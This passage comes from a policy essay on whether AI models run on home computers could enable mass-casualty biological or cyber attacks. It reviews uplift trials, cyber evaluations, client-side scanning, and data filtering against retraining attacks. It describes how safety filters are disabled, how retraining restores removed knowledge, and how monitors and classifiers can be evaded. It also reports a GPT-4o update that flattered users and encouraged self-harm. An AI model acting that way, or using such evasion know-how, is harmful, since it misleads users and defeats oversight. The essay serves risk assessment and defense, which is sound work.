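| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 150 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | Open | 152 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Closed | 159 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash is the most relevant to home use. The open model behind it has 35 billion parameters, so it fits on a gaming graphics card when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. It scores about as well as Claude Opus 4, which was Anthropic's best model nine months earlier. If these scores are a fair guide, a gaming computer can now run a model close to the leading ones of mid-2025.

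Progress from here may be slower than Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months implies. Osman (2026), an enthusiast for local AI, predicts in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that one gaming card will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027 and two years after GPT-5.2. A reasonable guess is that a new capability reaches rented servers four to seven months after it appears in a closed model, and gaming computers after one or two years.

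### Can AI turn a novice into a virologist?

AI models surpassed most human experts on written tests some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical virology lab problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent on the test. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, o3 did better than 94 percent of the experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were up to 90 percent better than experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments.

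These tests give the model a clear description of the problem, but a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it usefully, and then carry out the advice by hand.

To find out whether novices could do that, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial so far (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time, including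 o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters switched off. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks or so.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI. People with AI also got further through most tasks, even when they did not finish.

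Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, meaning AI made success less likely, to 2.6. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives only 1.3, although a 1.4-fold gain on each of several tasks could multiply into a large gain overall.

The participants' records help explain why. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos demonstrate the physical technique. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

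The result surprised forecasters and experts. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 skilled forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. On average, respondents expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks.

Too few people finished the work for the trial to rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect, such as AI making the work easy for most novices. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, so the true success rate for that group was probably below 13 percent.

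Unlike a real attacker, the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only four hours a day and could not ask anyone for help, limits a real attacker would not face.

A second study from February 2026, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices on biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the two studies, reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The tasks were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a fourfold gain on the computer and a 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory suggest that the remaining obstacle is largely tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people get from doing the work. A 2025 pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which five of ten novices used an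 earlier OpenAI model, also found no significant difference in the laboratory, though a study that small could detect only a very large one.

### Do experts gain more than novices?

AI may help people with laboratory training more, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. In a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists that Anthropic reported in 2026, those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on written plans for a dangerous project, and those without it scored 0.37. This trial, too, was done only on paper, and even the best plans were not fully workable.

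Skilled people start closer to success, but there are far fewer of them. A tool that helped only experienced virologists would raise the risk from a group that institutions already employ and can screen, but it would not let just anyone make a weapon. For the vulnerable world hypothesis, whether AI also helps graduates and then everyone else matters more than how much it helps experts. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for researchers to start piloting laboratory trials with experts now, and warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

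### What did the developers decide?

AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic's threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and use them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, so it added stricter safeguards. OpenAI has a similar category, "High", for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. In July 2025 it placed ChatGPT agent in this category as a precaution. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices.

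A company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that it exists, and the Active Site trial used models from this same generation without finding a large effect. But the companies relied partly on filters and monitoring, which do nothing once a model runs on somebody else's computer. By April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, though this does not prove greater skill in biology. Some open models are now roughly equal to the closed models the companies took precautions with, but those precautions did not carry over to the open ones.

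Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level. In biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the danger and went ahead.

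The method was good because it tested what a determined user could do rather than what the model did by default. But the reassurance quickly became outdated. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, and by January 2026 the unmodified Kimi K2.5 had a slightly higher general score than o3. Other developers may also be less careful. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI.

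### Could a cyberattack devastate civilization?

A cyberattack needs no laboratory skill, and an AI agent can do much of the work by itself. If running AI at home were already dangerous in any field, the danger would probably show up first in cyberattacks.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model stalled at around step 11, roughly as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had got. Running such an attack is cheap. At advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $85 with the Claude models. The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the test probably overstates what the model could do against a well-defended company.

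AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in cyberattack capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months as of October 2026. So the gap may have stopped narrowing, but by either estimate defenders have only about half a year before open models can do what closed models do now.

The evidence on the most dangerous skills is mixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in these skills, and Axios notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, included a test of how far a model could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 scored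 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker wants. The strongest closed models, with safeguards off, did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats this as a sign that the alarm may exceed the threat. It also reports that Z.ai, the model's developer, delayed publishing the weights because of cyber risk. Later evidence supports that caution. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model can therefore help attack widely used software, which shortens the time a company has to deliver a fix.

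But attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. Finding flaws also helps defenders, who can't fix a flaw until they know about it.

Even a large increase in attacks would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, and it is usually considered the costliest cyberattack so far. Halving a world GDP of $120 trillion for more than a decade would mean losing $60 trillion every year, equal to the damage from 6,000 NotPetyas.

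Computers are also fairly easy to restore. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but nearly all the machines were working again within about ten days.

A cyberattack would come closest to the threshold by causing the cascades that Manheim describes, in which electricity is cut off for so long that food, water and payments fail too. The attacker would have to keep the power off in many countries for months while engineers tried to restore it. Power companies use different equipment and can run some of it by hand, so a single flaw is unlikely to be enough. A state that had prepared for years might come much closer than a person with a gaming computer. Running AI at home is likely to make crime and sabotage worse, perhaps much worse, but there is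 no evidence so far that it lets individuals destroy civilization through software alone.

### The case that it is becoming a Type-1 vulnerability

Much of the reassuring evidence about biology concerns models that have since been surpassed, even by ones people can download. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. By then anyone who rented enough hardware could run Kimi K2.5, whose general score was slightly above o3's. The public therefore learned about the danger from one generation of closed models just as open models were catching up with it.

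Some of the novices' difficulties also came from the models' errors, such as wrong sequences and wrong materials. AI developers are working to remove such errors for the benefit of ordinary scientists. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer of them, and warn against treating their own results as an estimate of the worst case. If people also learn to use AI better, and machines take over more of the handwork, the need for tacit skill may protect the world less each year.

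The short lag leaves little time for physical defenses. The United States took almost two and a half years to revise its rules on DNA orders and bring them fully into effect, so half a year's notice of a dangerous capability would not be enough, and nobody could recall the model afterwards.

### The case that it is not

AI supplies information, but an attacker building a weapon still needs a laboratory, materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, and months of patience, which Righetti's estimates suggest few would-be attackers have. An attacker making a new organism also needs to test it on living hosts, a step that Montague considers by far the hardest and that a better chatbot does not perform.

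Righetti put the chance of an attack that causes an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year before any further help from AI. By a rough calculation, this would rise to 0.21 percent if AI made every serious attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to 0.39 percent at 2.6 times, the top of Hong and colleagues' range. These increases would be worrying, because the typical epidemic in Righetti's estimate kills 2.5 million people, but they are far from making the deaths of 1.2 billion extremely likely.

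To create the kind of vulnerability the hypothesis describes, AI would have to enable an enormous number of people to cause something far deadlier than the epidemic Righetti has in mind. Helping a novice do what trained virologists already can would not be enough.

Defenders also have AI, and usually better models. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because extortionists can change their tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has a point about hospitals, but Delangue's argument works fairly well for large software companies. It is weaker for pandemics, because a vaccine takes much longer to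 deliver than a software fix.

### The verdict, and what would change it

On the evidence of late 2026, running AI at home is not a Type-1 vulnerability. It does not itself destroy anything, no trial has shown that it makes a mass-casualty weapon easy for novices, and cyberattacks are too limited and too reversible to qualify. Most people are also limited by their hardware, since the models that fit on a laptop are much less capable than those that have caused the most concern.

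Personal inference could still help turn another technology into a Type-1 vulnerability. If engineered pathogens became deadly enough and the physical work easy enough, a private AI model might provide the last thing an attacker lacked, and it would already be on millions of computers. Current evidence suggests this is unlikely in the near term for people without training. There is much less evidence about people with some laboratory experience, whom the Active Site trial excluded.

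The most useful evidence would come from a new trial in which novices used current open-weight models with their safeguards removed. The novices would have to complete the whole project themselves with a harmless virus, including finding suppliers and setting up the equipment. If about half of them succeeded, the tacit-skill argument would fail, and the case for a Type-1 vulnerability would depend mainly on how deadly a pathogen they could make. If only 5 percent still succeeded after two more generations of models, novices would probably need something other than better advice.

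If AI raised the success rate from 5 to 50 percent, such a trial would usually detect the rise with about 20 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent would take about 140 in each group, but a rise that small would not make the weapon easy to produce. Testing science graduates and trained biologists in separate groups would show how much training people need to benefit from the AI's help.

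Laboratory trials cannot show whether AI has helped someone design a pathogen deadlier than any natural one, because nobody could test this safely. For cyberattacks, evidence that a home-run model could cause mass destruction would be an open-weight model that repeatedly took control of realistic power or water systems against skilled defenders and caused damage that engineers could not repair within weeks. Tests without defenders fall far short of this standard.

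The timing of these trials matters as much as their design. GovAI recommends new trials about every six months. Testing the best closed models would give the earliest warning, because people can usually run open models with similar capabilities on rented servers some months later, and on home computers later still. But Active Site needed two months for the experiment and almost six more to publish the results, which is about as long as open models take to catch up.

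## What would monitoring private AI use require, and would it help?

Suppose a new trial found that half of its novices could make a dangerous virus with advice from an AI model that runs on a gaming computer. A government could try to prevent this when a developer decides whether to release a model's weights, when people use the model through a company, or when they run it on their own machines.

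The decision to release a model's weights involves the fewest people. Until the developer publishes them, it holds the only copies, so it can test the model for months, change it, or keep it private.

When people use a model through a provider, the provider can see every request. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the provider can also check who its customers are and patch a model that turns out to be harmful. In 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. A company that only rents out computers has less control, because it does not normally read the requests.

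When someone runs an AI model on their own computer, their questions and the model's answers stay on that computer. Anyone tapping the internet connection would at most see the user download the model, and wouldn't see even that if the user got it from a friend on a USB drive. To learn what the user asks, the authorities would have to film the screen, as the High-tech Panopticon would, or install software on the computer to read the text.

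A monitoring program could come with the operating system, but the computer's owner could install a different one. Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially disable the safety filters that developers supply with open-weight models, and the same would be true of most software on a computer the user controls.

Controls built into the chips would be harder to remove. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, partly by controlling specialized chips. Such controls are more practical for policing the training of a leading model, which takes many thousands of advanced chips, than for policing conversations with a finished one. A graphics card does much the same arithmetic whether the model is discussing a virus or a cake recipe. Chips could instead be designed to run only models that have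 an approved monitor, but older chips would still run models without one.

### Scanning phones for images of child abuse

No country monitors private conversations with home AI models in this way. The nearest precedent is the attempt to find images of child sexual abuse on people's own devices. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) calls the method client-side scanning. Software on the device examines content before encryption or after decryption and reports any targeted material it finds.

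Apple's abandoned 2021 plan was about as restrained as such a system could be. The phone would have compared short fingerprints of the user's photographs with a list of fingerprints of known images. Resizing a picture barely changes its fingerprint, so small changes would not have hidden it. Users could have avoided the scan by not backing up their pictures to the cloud.

Abelson and colleagues, fourteen security researchers, concluded that Apple had not designed a secure, trustworthy and effective system, even though it had used some of the best people in the field. In their view, scanning everybody's devices is bulk interception even if software does it.

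The opt-out made Apple's plan more acceptable, but it would make monitoring meant to prevent mass destruction almost useless. Someone with illegal photographs could have escaped Apple's scan by changing one setting. A company that mainly wants to keep such pictures off its servers could accept that, but a government trying to stop a pandemic couldn't let people avoid monitoring so easily.

The European Union has debated a broader system since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that critics call Chat Control. It would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. In November 2025 the member states dropped the explicit obligation to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). Temporary rules adopted in July 2026 let companies scan messages voluntarily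 until April 3, 2028. According to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), the rules exempt end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, whose messages only the sender and recipient can read.

The permanent law is still unsettled. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content from the law, and at least nine countries want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and adults grooming children. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to specific suspects and require a judge's approval. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which is leading the talks for the member states, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encryption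 from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. Negotiators plan to finish on December 8, 2026, but that is far from certain.

Experts disagree about how well the technology works. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organization, considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy. By December 1, a total of 594 scientists and security experts had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The signatories argue that the matching methods are easy to evade and much less precise than companies claimed, and that nobody can yet detect new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. Both sides could be partly right, because a system that most offenders could evade might still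 find many images. A system meant to stop a pandemic would have to be much harder to evade.

After four and a half years, the EU still has no law requiring companies to scan people's devices, even for material that nearly everyone wants to eliminate. A law requiring scans of private conversations with an AI model would probably be harder to pass, at least before an attack happens.

### What could a scanner look for?

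Dangerous questioning of an AI model is harder to detect than known images of child abuse, which are illegal whoever has them and which a scanner can compare with a list. The questions have no fixed form, so a plotter can ask what a biology student would ask, in any language, and spread the questions over several weeks and several models. Each question may be innocent, and even the whole series could come from someone writing a thesis.

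Matching would work better for the models themselves, because a model's weights are a file. A government could ban a model and have every computer search for it. But compressing a model to fit a graphics card, or training it further, changes the numbers in the file, so an exact comparison would fail. Casper and colleagues list tracing the origin and spread of modified models as one of the field's open problems. A ban would also turn everyone who had downloaded the model legally into an offender.

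A scanner could search conversations for suspicious words. Abelson and colleagues report that Europol, the EU's police agency, used a multilingual list of about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns. They point out that if every device reported people who used enough of these words, the system would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. A similar list for biological weapons would flag nursing students and people who had just received a frightening diagnosis.

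Device monitoring is more plausible than it was in 2021 because AI has improved a great deal. A language model can classify a whole conversation in context far more accurately than a list of words can, and some AI companies already use classifiers to block dangerous requests on their own servers. But a company can keep the classifier on its server secret, change it overnight and compare many accounts. If the classifier runs on an attacker's home computer, the attacker may be able to disconnect from the internet and try different wordings until one gets through.

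The scanner could avoid this by sending every conversation to a government server. But people would then lose the privacy that is one of the main reasons they run AI at home. A lawyer who uses a home model to keep clients' documents confidential would have to send those documents to the authorities.

### After the weights are out

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

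Monitoring introduced after a dangerous AI model is released has to reach every copy. Suppose three million copies exist and the government puts a monitor on 99 percent of them. That leaves 30,000 unmonitored copies, and the owner of any one of them can make more. People with something to hide would try hardest to keep an unmonitored copy, so they would be overrepresented among the owners.

Monitoring in advance avoids this problem only if the monitoring system is already on people's computers when the dangerous model arrives. Suppose people replace their computers every five years and a law requires the system in all new ones. After one year 20 percent of computers would have it, and after two years 40 percent. If a new capability takes one or two years to spread from the best closed models to gaming computers, a government that acted only after seeing the danger in a closed model would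 be too late for most machines. It would have to start years earlier, without knowing whether such a model would ever exist.

Caution before release depends on far fewer people than monitoring private use does, but nearly all of them have to cooperate. If ten developers could each train a dangerous model, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping it private, the chance that all ten would keep it private would be only about 35 percent. As training gets cheaper, more developers will be able to make the same model, so caution is more likely to delay the danger than to prevent it.

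A delay is still valuable if people use it to build defenses, which also work against someone with an old copy of the model, a stolen one or no AI at all. The timing argument is therefore a reason for caution before release and for spending the extra time on defenses. Monitoring every home computer in advance has to start earliest and would be the most wasteful if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

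Barnett and Scher accept part of this argument but doubt that the defenses will be good enough, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. They prefer an international halt to the most advanced AI work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favor resilience, warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic interventions could make matters much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. If Barnett and Scher are right about defense, a delay of a year or two will not be enough. Even then, a halt would be better than monitoring home computers, because it would stop the dangerous model before anyone had a copy.

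### Testing before release

Casper and colleagues recommend that developers tamper with their own models before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and measure how dangerous they become. Even a careful test can only establish a minimum level of danger, because outsiders may later find a better way to retrain the model or connect it to tools that did not exist when it was tested.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first through a provider that monitors how people use it and only later as weights. This lets the developer reconsider before releasing the weights. A six-month hosted period would also give DNA suppliers and software companies that long to prepare. But researchers who need the weights would have to wait, and a competitor might publish first. A plotter who knew the provider was watching might also wait, so the trial period would mostly reveal accidents and careless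 misuse.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Software flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training text. Another used a small AI classifier to recheck some of them, so that fewer harmless documents were lost. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the models trained on filtered text did no worse than the others on unrelated subjects.

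The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on 300 million tokens of biology text related to such threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining, while the filtered models still resisted after 10,000. This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-center chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour.

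O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training text would be a bigger obstacle than getting computing power. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the harmless substitute text they used and its tests, and a dangerous collection would need experts to make. That would stop most novices from retraining a model alone, but they could still download one that somebody else had retrained, and people have already shared thousands of open models with their safeguards removed.

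The filtered models could also answer the questions when the researchers gave them the relevant scientific abstract. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics helped, but no combination of safeguards worked once attackers both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right text could read it without the model. This is true for a biologist, but a novice might still need the model to explain it.

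In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) later tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.1 million for a model trained with filtering alone.

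That is a twentyfold improvement. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model and grew with model size. But 2.1 million tokens is only about twenty books. Kimi K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 2,700 times as many as the largest model in the study, so nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

The two studies used different tests, which may explain why plain filtering withstood 300 million tokens of retraining in one and failed after 0.1 million in the other. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specialized biology, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts ordinary medical writing, which is probably much easier to relearn. Neither study measured whether a person could use the retrained model to make anything.

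Casper and colleagues also report that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. Its effectiveness is especially uncertain for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It also does nothing about models that are already public. Still, filtering is inexpensive, invades nobody's privacy, and would make home models less useful to the novices who cause the most concern. Developers therefore have good reason to use it in biology, even though an expert could undo it.

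### Checks on what an attacker still has to buy

Someone making a virus needs DNA, cells and equipment, whatever advice they get from an AI model on their home computer. Suppliers can screen DNA orders without knowing which model the customer used, and the sequence ordered is much better evidence than a question about virology. Screening has gaps, but closing them would be easier than monitoring every computer.

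Cyberattacks have no such step, so defenders have to rely on finding and fixing flaws before attackers can use open models to exploit them. Scanning home computers would be a poor substitute, because an attacker could run the model on a rented or stolen machine in another country.

### The case for monitoring home computers anyway

The best argument for device monitoring is that a conversation with an AI model may reveal a person's purpose, which cameras usually cannot show. A novice who relies on a model for months to help make a virus might tell it what the virus is for, because otherwise the advice would not fit the plan. Monitoring could identify this person before they place their first order with a supplier.

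Even an imperfect monitor would help. If attackers are rare, stopping half of them roughly halves the risk. AI also helps the least skilled attackers most, and some of them would never think to disable the monitor. A government could limit the burden by having the software look only for AI assistance with mass-casualty weapons and report only conversations that several separate checks flagged.

This argument is strongest for a weapon with common ingredients and instructions too difficult for most people to follow without help. If the ingredients are scarce, governments can control those instead. If the instructions are simple, as with easy nukes, people can follow them from a printed sheet without asking an AI, so there is no conversation to monitor.

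### The case against

The burden would fall almost entirely on innocent people. Suppose ten million people run AI at home and one in a million of them is planning an attack. A scanner with a 3 percent error rate, similar to the rate the scientists' letter describes for detecting grooming, would flag 300,000 lawful users to find at most ten plotters. Many of the 300,000 would be biologists, doctors and students, and some would stop asking useful questions.

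The ten plotters could also evade the monitor easily, so it would mainly catch careless people. Removing a monitor takes far less skill than making a virus, and only one person has to work out how and publish the method. Someone who only needs advice could get it from an AI running on an old computer that never goes online.

Putting the same monitor on every computer would also create new dangers. Abelson and colleagues warn that criminals, foreign governments and abusive partners could exploit scanning software to spy on its users. A government could also use it to search for other material. In 2020, before Apple announced its plan, the EU was already discussing client-side scanning for terrorism as well as child abuse.

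The case against monitoring everyone is stronger on present evidence, because home AI has not made mass destruction easy, and a monitor that is easy to remove would do little if it had. That does not rule out monitoring a suspect. If a DNA supplier reported a customer who had ordered pieces of a dangerous virus under a false name, a judge could let the police monitor that person's computer, much as the European Parliament wants for messages. The police would need to do this secretly, before the suspect had a reason to switch to another machine. They would be watching one computer instead of ten million, though they would miss a plotter who never aroused suspicion.
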